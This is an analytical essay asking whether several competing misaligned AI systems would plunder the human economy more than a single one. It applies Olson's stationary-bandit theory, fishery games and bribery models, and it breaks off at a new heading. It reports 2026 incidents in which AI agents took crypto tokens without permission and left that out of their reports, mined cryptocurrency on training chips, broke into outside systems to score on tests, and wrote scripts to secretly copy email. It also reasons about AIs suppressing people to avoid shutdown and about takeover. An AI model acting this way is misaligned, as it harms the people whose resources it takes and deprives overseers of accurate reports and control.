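# Would competing misaligned AI systems plunder the human economy more than a single one?

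## What stake would a misaligned AI have in human output, and why does the number of AIs matter?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and does not value human welfare for its own sake. It need not be hostile. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses the familiar example of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system needs zinc, which people own, and it will buy or steal the zinc depending on which uses fewer of its resources.

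As long as AI systems run on power stations, factories and repair crews that people operate, a misaligned system loses something whenever people produce less, so it has a selfish reason to keep them productive. The economist Mancur Olson argued that one settled bandit takes less from a population than many competing bandits do. If that carries over to AI, several rival systems could ruin an economy that a single one would have exploited for decades. Thompson, however, expects rivalry to protect people wherever they can flee from one AI to another.

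### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems are self-sufficient once they can keep themselves running and growing without human labour. Until then, they depend on people. Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died, using whatever chips, mines, power plants and robots they had. This requires deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could in principle run every machine in its supply chain is still dependent if people are the ones running them.

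Today's systems fail the test at every stage. People build and maintain the power plants and the grid, and Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that even very capable AIs, if suddenly left alone, might struggle to build enough robots in time to keep the electricity on. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, discuss many of the other stages in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Google and others design their own chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC remains the bottleneck for making them, and Cotra says that AI companies already strain its capacity. Construction requires physical labor, and the humanoid robots that might supply it, as Cotra understands it, exist only in the thousands or tens of thousands and are not very useful yet. Repair depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if the whole semiconductor workforce vanished and left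 its machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Someone also has to pay for all of this. Private investors put about $150 billion into AI worldwide in 2024, according to figures Thompson cites. It isn't clear that AI systems could earn enough to replace that money. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence still listed running a profitable vending machine among the things Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not do, though its successors may well do better.

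Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long the dependence will last, and both forecasts are little more than considered guesses. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives. He points to delivery robots and self-driving taxis, which worked years before they became widespread. Cotra expects companies to automate the jobs that chip production depends on because doing so is profitable, and she suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware.

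The size of the AIs' stake may depend less on the date than on how many people they would need along the way. Cotra and Lee can both picture an AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, well before robots can do everything those workers do. Cotra finds it plausible that only thousands of people would be necessary, alongside millions of robots. Lee guesses tens of millions, because the work would include many different jobs in different places, such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole. An AI that needed that many workers would also need something close to a whole economy to feed, house and train them. If Cotra is right, it would have a selfish reason to look after a few thousand people, but not anyone else.

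An AI might still find human work useful after it had stopped needing it. Thompson points out that even a system that made zinc better than any human could leave the job to people, because its computing power has better uses. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it could extend the AI's stake in human output past the point of self-sufficiency, though how far is doubtful. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to let people work with the resources they have, but not to leave them the land and electricity once it could get more out of them itself.

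### What taking could mean

The take is the share of human output that an AI, or all the AIs together, removes without paying for it. An AI that sells its services and pays for its electricity has a take of zero, however rich it becomes.

The obvious ways for an AI to take human output are theft and fraud, such as emptying accounts or billing for goods that never arrive. It could also extort money, for example by threatening to shut down a hospital's network unless the hospital pays, or divert computing power by running its own work on chips that somebody else has bought. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of such diversion on a very large scale. In a September 2026 essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, meaning a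 network of hijacked computers. Thompson would also count pollution as taking, because it uses up other people's resources without paying for them.

An AI with enough influence over a government could gain resources without committing a crime. It could steer the budget towards data centres and power lines, which taxpayers would fund as they fund roads. Any number of AIs can send false invoices to the same company, but a national budget is usually under one party's control, so an AI that controlled one would have more of a stake in the country's future output than an AI that lived off fraud.

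### The argument in four premises

A commons is a resource that several parties can draw on and none can close to the others. The standard example, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave in 1968, is a pasture open to every herdsman. Each herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole gain from it, while the damage to the grass hurts every herd, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails.

Put human output in the place of the grass and the worry about rival AIs becomes an argument with four premises:

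1. The AIs depend on human output.
2. They can take from it without paying.
3. Several of them can reach the same output.
4. None of them controls the others.

**Therefore:** together they take more than a single AI in sole possession would, and people end up producing less.

The argument concludes only that competing AIs would take more than a single one, so it would still hold if a lone AI took half of everything people make and five rivals took three quarters. It also assumes that the lone AI cares about next year's output. A single system that expected to lose control within a month would have little reason to hold back, and might take as much as the rivals would.

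If the AIs have become self-sufficient, the first premise fails. No AI then has anything to lose when people stop producing, so the argument about numbers no longer applies and people lose the protection that the AIs' dependence gave them. Cotra links self-sufficiency to extinction for this reason. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". She also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The other three premises matter most in that situation.

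If the second premise fails, the AIs have to buy what they want. Courts, good computer security or the ability to shut the AIs down might each be enough to make theft less attractive than trade. More AIs would then mean more customers, and people would probably get better prices for what they produce.

The third premise, which is easier to overlook, is that the AIs' claims overlap, so that several can take from the same people at the same time. Ten AIs do not make a commons if each has its own population and can keep the others away from it. Each would then bear the full loss from any production it discouraged, much as a single AI would. How far claims would overlap depends a good deal on the form of taking, since control of a territory excludes rivals and access over the internet mostly does not.

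As for the fourth, one AI might be strong enough to police the rest, or the AIs might form a cartel, agreeing to limit their joint take to what a single AI would choose. Either way, they would act much like a single taker. People would still not be free, but the particular harm that comes from having many AIs would be gone.

### What AI agents have done so far

No known AI system lives off the human economy in this way. But in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got into a great many places without permission, and some of what they did there looks like taking.

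The case closest to theft involved almost no money. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, an internal OpenAI model was assigned in June to get a trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network. It had no funds for the fees and no permission to spend any. After failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (in effect, their passwords) were public, found a wallet with enough tokens, and used them to pay the fees. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later.

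There is also a precedent for an AI diverting computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes ROME, an experimental agent that used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to. The researchers attributed this to a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success.

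According to these accounts, neither agent kept what it had taken so that it could pay for its own operation, or came back for more year after year. The wallet agent was trying to finish the job it had. Likewise, in the best-known intrusion, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to score well on a hacking test. Fortune (2026) observed that they were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. OpenAI calls such incidents misalignment, but it uses the word for behaviour that breaks instructions or safety rules. That is a much weaker condition than an AI having goals of its own that give no weight to human welfare.

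The incidents are more relevant to the second and third premises. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic acknowledged intrusions by their own models, which they traced to misconfigured tests. So agents from several developers can already reach outside systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*, the agency issued an advisory in October on agents that had entered Indian organisations' systems, and none of the victims had noticed by themselves. This makes the lack of a known case slightly less reassuring. A small, steady theft could probably go on for some time before anyone noticed, though one large enough to dent a country's output could not.

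OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September with six reports of misalignment, and a month later the company's public tracker listed 19 incidents, by Grigera Naón's count. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging 80 incidents of lost control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one of the newest disclosures, dated 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them. IBTimes UK reports that investigations into a run of outages that month at American companies and the aviation authority pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The outages had set off talk of superintelligence.

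Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* treats criminals who direct AI tools as separate from misaligned AI. Its example is a September campaign against print-management software that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. People chose those targets for their own motives.

### Who has asked the question

Few people have written about this question. Thompson says that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and that most of what they have written weighs the risk against faster growth. He names a 2018 paper by Joshua Gans as a rare exception. Gans argued that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it could not control the other AIs to which it delegated the work. This is the fourth premise applied to a single AI's plans. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*,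 an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that multiply and compete for every economic niche. However, its agents start by earning more than they spend, and it presents its scenarios as parables.

Thompson comes closest, but in his model of competition each rival AI has a monopoly on theft in its own area, so the third premise does not hold there. He mentions many AIs with weak claims on the same people only as one way an AI might get a single chance to steal. The usable models of that case mostly come from work on human bandits, governments and fisheries.

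## Why did Olson think one bandit takes less than many?

Mancur Olson got the idea from reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits, and he defeated the fairly large army of the bandit White Wolf, whose men robbed a place and moved on. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) says that most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson, because Feng stayed and kept stealing from them.

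Olson attributed this to Feng's monopoly on theft. Farmers who expect any passing gang to carry off the harvest have little reason to plant much, so the gangs find little to steal. If farmers instead pay one regular tax and can count on keeping the rest, they will plant more and buy better tools. Olson called thieves like White Wolf roving bandits. A stationary bandit, such as Feng, holds a territory, taxes it year after year and keeps other thieves out. He gains by taking only part of what people produce, stopping anyone else from robbing or killing them, and spending some of the money on things that raise output, such as flood defences. Olson called a stake large enough to have this effect an encompassing interest.

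### The tax that brings in the most

If the bandit takes a share *t* of people's total income *Y*, his revenue is *t* × *Y*. When he raises *t*, people work and invest less, so he gets a larger share of a smaller income. His revenue peaks where these two effects cancel out.

Olson gave an example in *Power and Prosperity*, published posthumously in 2000. Counago and Spaves' 2008 blog post *What do you mean, "Metaphor"?* reproduces the passage. A bandit who cuts his tax from 51% to 50% raises output from 98 to 100. His revenue rises only from 49.98 to 50, so he is about as well off as he can be. At very high rates, the gain from a cut is much larger. Going from 95% to 90% doubles what people keep, from 5% to 10%, and Olson thought that output and revenue might then grow several times over.

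The peak also shows how much damage the bandit will tolerate. A small tax increase would bring in an extra dollar if people kept producing the same amount. But they produce less, and the bandit loses his share *t* of the lost output. He breaks even when that loss equals one dollar, which happens when output falls by 1/*t* dollars. If the peak is at a tax rate of one third, the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars of income, including one he would have taken in tax.

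The same reasoning applies to public goods. A ruler who receives one third of any gain in national income pays the whole cost of a new levee but gets back only a third of the income it adds. He keeps spending until his last dollar raises national income by only three dollars. He won't fund a project that returns two dollars for each dollar spent, though the country would be better off with it. Under this reciprocal rule, a ruler whose share is *S* stops taking when the last dollar he takes costs others 1/*S* dollars, and stops spending when the last dollar he spends adds 1/*S* dollars to national income.

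Under this rule, anyone with a small share in the economy has little selfish reason to limit the damage they do to it. In Olson's example, a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning power, so it has no selfish reason to stop seeking favours until they cost the country at least a hundred times what its members gain. An ordinary thief in a society of a million people bears about a millionth of the damage his thefts do to the economy, so he ignores that damage and takes all he can.

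Income earned honestly also counts towards the share. Olson imagines a ruling majority that earns three fifths of national income in the market and takes another fifth through taxes. Its total share is four fifths, so it stops taking more when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25. By the same logic, a misaligned AI that earned a lot by selling its services would take less than one that got all its income from theft, because a shrinking economy would also reduce its sales.

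Olson's 1993 essay makes the case informally. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), he and Martin McGuire proved that a majority with market earnings always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share of the country's income, it redistributes nothing and pays for the ideal amount of public goods. Their model supports the claim that a bigger stake means more restraint. But it covers only a single period, so it doesn't formally show that a bandit who stays takes less than one who leaves.

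### Number, duration and exclusion

Feng and White Wolf differed in three ways. The villages Feng taxed faced one thief, while a village without such a protector might face many gangs. Feng expected to be there the following year, and White Wolf didn't. Feng could also keep other thieves out. Olson called the bad case "uncoordinated competitive theft", which describes the number of thieves and their lack of control over each other, while "roving" describes how long they stay.

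His other examples vary these conditions separately, which makes it possible to see what each of them does.

| Taker | Do others take from the same people? | Does the taker expect to stay? | What the taker takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief in a city of a million | Yes, many | Usually | Everything in the till |
| Small lobby | Yes, many | Yes | More and more, until the cost to the country is about 100 times the gain |
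| Gang passing through | Possibly | No | Everything it finds |
| Mafia family with a secure monopoly on local crime | Only the government's tax collectors | Yes | A protection fee well below 100% |
| Secure warlord | No | Yes | The tax that brings in the most |
| Ruler with one year left | No | No | The tax, plus any asset worth more than a year's tax on it |

Rivalry and short tenure can each ruin an economy without the other. The thief and the lobby plan to stay, but they take without restraint because so many others draw on the same income. The ruler with a year left has no rivals, but he plunders because he has no future income to protect.

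Having many bandits does no harm by itself, though, as long as their claims don't overlap. China had many warlords in Feng's day, and any who could hold his territory had a reason to look after it. The Mafia family is a mild case of overlap, because the government taxes the same residents. Olson thought this gave the family a weaker interest in the neighbourhood than a warlord had in his territory.

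Exclusion and duration are also linked. In a note, Olson says that war can leave a ruler unsure which land he will hold next year. The ruler then has less interest in any particular piece of land, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere. If he has no idea which land he will keep, he behaves like a roving bandit.

Rival AIs with access to the same companies and bank accounts would look more like the lobbies than like White Wolf, since the lobbies are permanent, draw on one economy and can't exclude each other. The word "roving" is a little misleading, because an AI might plan to live off the human economy for fifty years and still take too much from it if a rival would get whatever it left behind.

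Olson did describe one situation in which overlapping rivals behaved well. When no leader could defeat the others, and their followers lived too mixed together to divide the land, the leaders' best option was to share power. He thought this was roughly what happened in England after 1689, when the rival groups accepted a Parliament that included them all, along with independent courts and a Bill of Rights. A similar settlement among AIs might not benefit people. The English leaders' followers owned property and signed contracts, so secure rights were useful to their own side. Misaligned AIs might protect their dealings with each other but not people's rights.

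### The settled bandit takes all he profitably can

Olson did not think stationary bandits were kind. He had read about a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and will fix it, as the owner of a house fixes bad wiring. Olson agreed that a king would make repairs but thought the comparison misleading. The owner of one house can't charge much more than other landlords do, while an autocrat is more like the owner of everything in the country, including people's labour, and charges a monopoly price for all of it.

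The single bandit's restraint therefore ends at the revenue peak, beyond which a higher tax would bring in less money. Olson says that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and that the Roman Empire eventually pushed its taxes at least to the peak. A ruler can always spend more on armies, prestige and conquest. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, which is better for them than a wolf, but the rancher still raises them for his own gain.

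This applies to an AI with a fixed goal at least as well as it applies to a king. A system that makes paperclips can always use more zinc. How much it would leave people depends on how they respond to its taking. Olson notes that the more production falls at a given tax rate, the lower the bandit's best rate. Heavy taxes therefore bring in much less from people who can hide their income, work less or leave than from people who have to keep working to eat.

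A clever enough taker might also avoid the trade-off. Olson credits Stalin with an innovation that let communist regimes take a larger share of output than any other governments had. Roughly, they took most of what people would have produced anyway and rewarded extra effort more generously, for example through bonuses. An AI with detailed information about every worker could probably do this better than Soviet planners. It might then take a larger share than a group of clumsy rivals would, while reducing output less.

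In that case, a single AI could take less than many would without leaving people better off. It would still have a reason to keep output high, so Olson's argument would hold to that extent, but nearly all the benefit might go to the AI. His argument is stronger on how much people produce than on how much they keep.

The other limit that Olson himself put on the theory is short tenure. According to the abstract of his 1993 article, a ruler who expects to be gone soon gains by seizing any asset that would yield less in tax over his remaining time than it is worth now. If a factory is worth $10 million and brings in $1 million a year in tax, then, leaving interest aside, a ruler who expects twenty more years in power will leave it alone, and one who expects five will seize it. The ruler with five years left will also stop paying his debts and print money. Even when an autocrat expects a long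 reign, no court can hold him to a promise never to confiscate anything, so people invest less than they would if they could trust him. Olson admits that his basic model is too optimistic because it ignores this.

Olson's argument doesn't depend on the ruler being human, so an AI that expected to lose control soon would have the same incentive to plunder as a king in his last year. Olson thought that hereditary succession had helped some countries because a king who cared about his heir gave more weight to the country's future. An AI might also care about the economy's future after losing control if it expected its successor to share its goal.

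### Does the bandit want revenue?

The economist Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by Olson's argument. In *Are stationary bandits better?* on Marginal Revolution, he points out that the argument treats the stationary bandit as something close to a profit-maximiser. Stalin and Mao may instead have been maximising personal power, or something stranger.

Olson partly answered this by counting military power and prestige among the things that rulers spend revenue on. He wrote that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large proportion of the country's output. Someone who wants power usually needs money to get it. But a ruler will sometimes give up revenue for power, for instance by getting rid of capable people he fears, and Olson's formula doesn't cover that.

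This part of Cowen's objection is weaker against an AI whose fixed goal takes a lot of resources. The paperclip system has no vanity, and it would probably come closer to maximising revenue than any dictator has. But some fixed goals need few resources. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were only trying to get a good test score. An AI with a goal like that might need the economy only to keep its own hardware running, and whether the rest prospered or collapsed might not matter to its goal. Olson's argument applies to an AI only if more output would help it achieve its goal.

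Cowen's second point is harder to answer. A stationary bandit has more to lose than a roving one, so he may try harder to keep control of the population. He may resist liberalisation for fear that a richer, freer society would overthrow him.

Another economist, James Robinson, modeled this problem. In *When is a State Predatory?* (1999), he argues that development usually upsets the existing distribution of power, which gives rulers a reason to oppose it. A regime may then be more likely to become predatory the larger its stake in the country and the more it values the future, nearly the reverse of what Olson expected. In a later version of the paper, Robinson (2001) considers public investment that makes society richer but also helps people outside the ruling group compete for power. Rulers tend to invest too little when holding power is very valuable, and when the country is rich in natural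 resources or lacks the human capital that would make public investment productive.

This carries over to AI fairly well. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running, so a misaligned AI would have a reason to worry about people shutting it down. Good universities and computers outside its control would raise output, but they would also help people act against it. A single AI might therefore keep people less educated and less organised than one that only maximised revenue would. The danger seems greatest if the AI already controls its own mines and power stations and needs few skilled workers.

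Having several AIs might help people here. If one AI spends resources on keeping people weak, all the others benefit too, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others, just as each has too little reason to pay for a levee. Olson's logic about public goods would then work in people's favour, because the AIs may underinvest in subjugating them. This would be less true if one AI could subjugate people by itself with few resources.

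### Could people do better without a settled bandit?

Leeson (2007), in *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation*, considers a proposal for private communities in which one owner provides everything and residents agree to the terms by contract. In principle, parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly can keep such agreements without a court, since anyone who cheats loses future business. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Leeson argues that the mechanism may break down when one party is physically stronger than the others. The owner then does best by breaking the contracts and extorting the most profitable amount from the tenants.

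Leeson's argument doesn't contradict Olson, whose stationary bandit also extorts as much as it profitably can. It is more of a problem for the hope that a dominant AI would keep a bargain with people because it wanted to continue trading with them. Repeated dealing would give the AI a reason not to ruin them, but not necessarily a reason to honour the terms. The argument depends on the difference in strength, so it applies to an AI with a fixed goal only once people can no longer restrain it. As long as they can shut it down or take its assets through the courts, they aren't in the tenants' position.

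Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001) challenges Olson's comparison of one bandit with many. In their model, a state whose rulers tax people for their own benefit can leave both output and popular welfare lower than under organised banditry, or even anarchy. Public goods don't prevent this, because the rulers choose goods that raise revenue. Once taxes adjust, the rulers' ability to provide such goods can make people worse off. A road might have this effect if it helped tax collectors reach farmers more than it helped farmers reach the market.

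Olson could reply that this shows only what can happen. He assumed that anarchy leaves almost nothing to steal. If he was right, nearly any stable government is an improvement. The disagreement is partly about how bad anarchy is, and evidence on bandits and warlords is more relevant to that question than another model would be.

For AI, the most useful part of Moselle and Polak's objection is probably its point about reach. An AI that controlled a government could see most transactions and tax nearly all of them. Several AIs living off fraud might be greedier wherever they got in, but they might get into far fewer places, and people could move their savings somewhere safer. The single AI could then easily take more. But this would compare one strong taker with several weak ones, and the difference in strength might matter more than the difference in number. To find out what rivalry adds,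 we have to compare a lone AI with competing AIs that have access to the same output.

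## How much more do several takers extract than one?

Suppose a lone AI and each of several rivals are equally good at stealing and can reach the same output, so the two cases differ only in the number of AIs. The toy model below illustrates the effect of that number. Its figures are made up, and it leaves out time, fighting and agreements between the AIs.

### A toy model

If nobody steals, people produce an output of 1. Each AI chooses what share of output to take, and *T* is the sum of those shares. People respond only to this total, and they produce 1 − *T*. If the AIs together take 40%, for example, output falls to 0.6, of which the AIs collect 0.24 and people keep 0.36.

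A lone AI that takes a share *t* collects *t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is one half. This is the revenue peak from Olson's argument. At that share, output falls to 0.5, and the AI and the people get 0.25 each.

With several AIs, each chooses its own share and treats the others' shares as fixed. If the others take *R* in total, an AI that takes *t* collects *t*(1 − *R* − *t*). Its best choice is (1 − *R*)/2, half of what the others leave. When all *n* AIs choose this way, each takes 1/(*n* + 1). For example, two AIs each take a third, which is half of the two thirds that the other leaves.

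Together, the AIs then take a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of output, and output is 1/(*n* + 1). Their joint revenue is the product, *n*/(*n* + 1)². People keep 1/(*n* + 1)², the same amount that each AI gets.

| Number of AIs | Total take | Output | Joint revenue | What people keep (and what each AI gets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
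| 10 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The second AI does the most damage. When it arrives, output falls by a third and people keep less than half of what they kept before. An eleventh AI would raise the total take by less than one percentage point.

### Why the rivals end up poorer

Ten AIs together collect only a third of what one would, although they take a much larger share. This can happen even if none of them makes a mistake.

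Suppose two AIs begin by splitting what a lone AI would take. Each takes 25%, output is 0.5, and each collects 0.125. If the first AI then raises its share to 37.5%, output drops to 0.375 and it collects 0.141. The second still takes 25%, but of a smaller output, so it collects only 0.094. The second AI loses twice what the first gains, but the first has no reason to care about that.

The second AI's best response is to take more as well. If they keep adjusting to each other, each ends up taking a third and collecting 0.111, less than it started with. If either went back to 25% alone, it would collect even less. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither AI can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

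Olson's reciprocal rule describes the same thing in dollars. A lone AI with half of output stops when the last dollar it takes costs the economy two dollars. If five rivals have a sixth of output each, each stops only when the last dollar it takes costs the economy six dollars.

Fisheries have the same problem. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) models fish that spread out across an area. The model has an equilibrium in which the total catch shrinks towards zero as the number of fishers grows.

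The toy model also has a worse equilibrium than the one in the table, in which two AIs both try to take everything and people produce nothing. Neither AI would gain by holding back alone. I see no strong reason to expect AIs to end up there, since they would all prefer the other equilibrium, but a group that started out by looting might find it hard to stop.

### Who pays for repairs?

Under the same rule, a lone AI will spend a dollar only if doing so adds more than two dollars to output. The threshold is three dollars for each of two rivals, six for each of five, and eleven for each of ten.

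Suppose a repair to the power grid costs $1 million and adds $4 million to output. A lone AI would collect $2 million of that, so it would pay for the repair. Each of five rivals would collect about $670,000, so none of them would pay, although together they would collect $3.3 million. People wouldn't pay either, because they would keep only a sixth of the gain. Under a lone AI they would keep half, so the repair would be worth paying for even if the AI refused to help.

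This applies only to things the AIs share. If an AI builds robots or a generator that its rivals can't reach, it keeps the whole benefit. Rivalry might therefore push AIs to put less into the human economy and more into their own equipment, which could make them self-sufficient sooner. The table doesn't include this downside of rivalry, and we can't estimate its size from the toy model.

### The fish war

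The toy model leaves out the future. In a real economy, machines, power lines and trained workers carry over from one year to the next, so an AI that takes too much now will have less to take later. This might make rivals more careful.

Levhari and Mirman studied this problem in *The Great Fish War* (1980), after a series of international conflicts over fishing rights. In their model, two countries catch fish from the same stock every year, and the fish they leave behind breed. The stock is measured relative to its size when nobody fishes. Next year's stock equals the amount left this year raised to the power *a*, a number between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.5, if the countries leave a quarter of the full stock, it grows to half by the next year.

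Each country also values a payoff next year at *b* times the same payoff today, where *b*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Both want large catches, but with diminishing returns. Doubling a small catch is worth as much to them as doubling a large one. They base each year's catch on the current stock and ignore who caught what in the past.

A single owner would leave a fraction *ab* of the stock. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, go through the derivation for two countries, and the same steps work for any number. If each of *n* users catches a fraction *λ* of the stock, the condition for nobody to want to change is:

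1 − *nλ* = *ab* × (1 − (*n* − 1)*λ*)

The left side is the fraction that the users leave. On the right, *ab* is what a single owner would leave, and the bracket is the part of any extra fish next year that the rivals won't catch. Solving for *λ* shows that the users leave *ab*/(*n* − (*n* − 1)*ab*) of the stock. With *a* = 0.5, this gives:

| Number of users | Stock left each year, *b* = 0.95 | Stock left each year as *b* approaches 1 |
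|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 5 | 15% | 17% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% |

The last column matches output in the toy model. With *a* = 0.5 and very patient users, the fish war settles at a stock of 1/(*n* + 1) and a joint catch of *n*/(*n* + 1)², so adding future periods doesn't change the result.

Patience helps so little because rivals catch much of what a patient user leaves for next year. With five users who value next year almost as much as this year (*b* = 0.95), each catches about 17% of the stock, so the other four catch 68% of any extra fish that one of them leaves. Each user therefore has little reason to save.

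Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. If he is right, that is evidence that a lone AI would hold back, but much weaker evidence that several AIs with access to the same economy would. They would probably also need to respond to each other's past behaviour, for example by punishing an AI that took too much. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out when users of the same fishery can sustain smaller catches this way.

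### Could rivalry decide whether the economy survives?

In the fish war, the stock shrinks but never disappears, because a small stock recovers very quickly. A depleted economy may recover more slowly. Amir and Nannerup also consider a resource that grows by a fixed percentage each year, whatever its size.

Suppose the resource grows by 8% a year when nobody touches it, and *b* is 0.95. A single owner leaves 95% of the resource each year, so it still grows by 2.6%. Two users leave about 90%, and it shrinks by 2.3% a year. Five leave 79%, and it shrinks by more than 14% a year. At 30% growth, the resource would survive in all three cases, while at 4% it would disappear even under a single owner. The number of users therefore decides whether the resource survives only at intermediate growth rates, though that range widens as more users join.

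Some of what AIs might take, such as people's existing savings, doesn't grow back. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, study a shared stock of this kind. They find that players use it up faster when there are more of them and more slowly when they are more patient. But even players who don't discount the future run it down. In one version of their model, two such players take about 76% of what is left each period.

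How fast they do this depends on what they want. In Mitra and Sorger's model, players take more when an extra unit is worth nearly as much to a player who has a lot as to one who has little. A paperclip maker presumably values its billionth paperclip about as much as its first, so it has little reason to spread its consumption over time and would lose little by grabbing savings before its rivals did. The fish war assumes that users have strongly diminishing returns, so it may understate how much AIs with goals like this would take.

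Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, proved that adding a player raises the total rate of extraction in a class of such games, with or without random shocks to the resource. The class contains every game with exactly one equilibrium in which all players take the same fixed fraction of the stock. They chose this class because other games are hard to solve, so the result is fairly general but doesn't cover every such game.

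Amir and Nannerup show one surprising exception. The excess disappears completely if users of the fishery must commit at the start to a fixed catch for every future year. If one user leaves more fish, the others can't respond by catching more, so saving fish is worthwhile again. AIs that each needed a fixed amount of electricity, and had no use for more, might behave a little like this. But the exception wouldn't help in the toy model, where one AI's taking immediately reduces the output that the others draw on.

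### Do people have to pay every taker?

So far, each AI has taken what it wanted directly. An AI that extorts money has to get someone to pay, so it matters whether paying one AI is enough.

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, compared three ways of organising bribery. In communist Russia, roughly speaking, one organisation controlled all the permits a business needed. It had a reason to keep the total bribe down, because a business that gave up on one permit would stop paying for the rest. After communism, separate agencies each controlled a permit and set their own bribes. An agency that raised its price drove some businesses away, but most of the lost bribes would have gone to other agencies. The total bribe went up and fewer businesses paid it. In the third arrangement, several officials can issue the same permit, as with American passports. If one clerk asks for a bribe, the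 applicant can go to another, so competition pushes the bribe towards zero.

The toy model's mathematics also applies to separate agencies that each charge businesses a bribe. Suppose the values of possible projects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a business goes ahead if its project is worth more than the total bribe. A single organisation then charges 0.5, two independent agencies charge a total of 0.67, and five charge a total of 0.83. As the number of agencies rises, their joint revenue falls in the same way as the AIs' does.

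For AI, the three cases might look like this:

| Who controls what | AI example | What the victim pays |
|---|---|---|
| One AI controls everything the victim needs | An AI can cut off a factory's power, network and bank account | The amount that brings in the most |
| Each AI controls something different that the victim needs | One AI can cut the power, another the network and a third the bank account | More in total, and more factories close |
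| Several AIs can supply the same thing | Three AIs each run a payment network, and the factory needs only one | Close to what the service costs to provide |

When several AIs can reach the same victim, the effect therefore depends on whether each can block something the victim needs or provide it. If two AIs can each shut down a hospital's network, the hospital gets nothing by paying only one of them, so the second AI makes extortion worse. If each can restore the network and neither can stop the other from doing so, the hospital can pay whichever charges less, so the second AI makes extortion harder.

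I think blocking is the more natural assumption for misaligned AIs that have broken into human systems. Breaking a network is usually easier than keeping one running, and an AI that could supply a service could often sabotage a rival's version of it. Thieves who empty bank accounts are like the blockers, because being robbed by one doesn't protect anyone from the next. Thompson's rival AIs are closer to the passport clerks, because people can move from one to another.

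Shleifer and Vishny also argued that bribery does much more damage than taxation because it has to stay secret. The same would probably be true of AIs that had to hide what they took. An AI that took money through false invoices, for example, would want companies to keep buying things that are hard to inspect, even if something simpler would be more useful. But this damage comes from secrecy rather than rivalry, so a lone AI hiding from the authorities would cause it too, while one that openly controlled a government would not.

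They thought corruption was worst under weak governments that couldn't control their own agencies. Similarly, a single AI system with a thousand copies might behave like a thousand takers if each copy cared only about its own budget. Ten different systems that all followed one coordinator would behave like one taker. The result in the toy model depends on the number of independent decisions about how much to take, which might be very different from the number of AI companies or models.

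### When does an extra AI make little difference?

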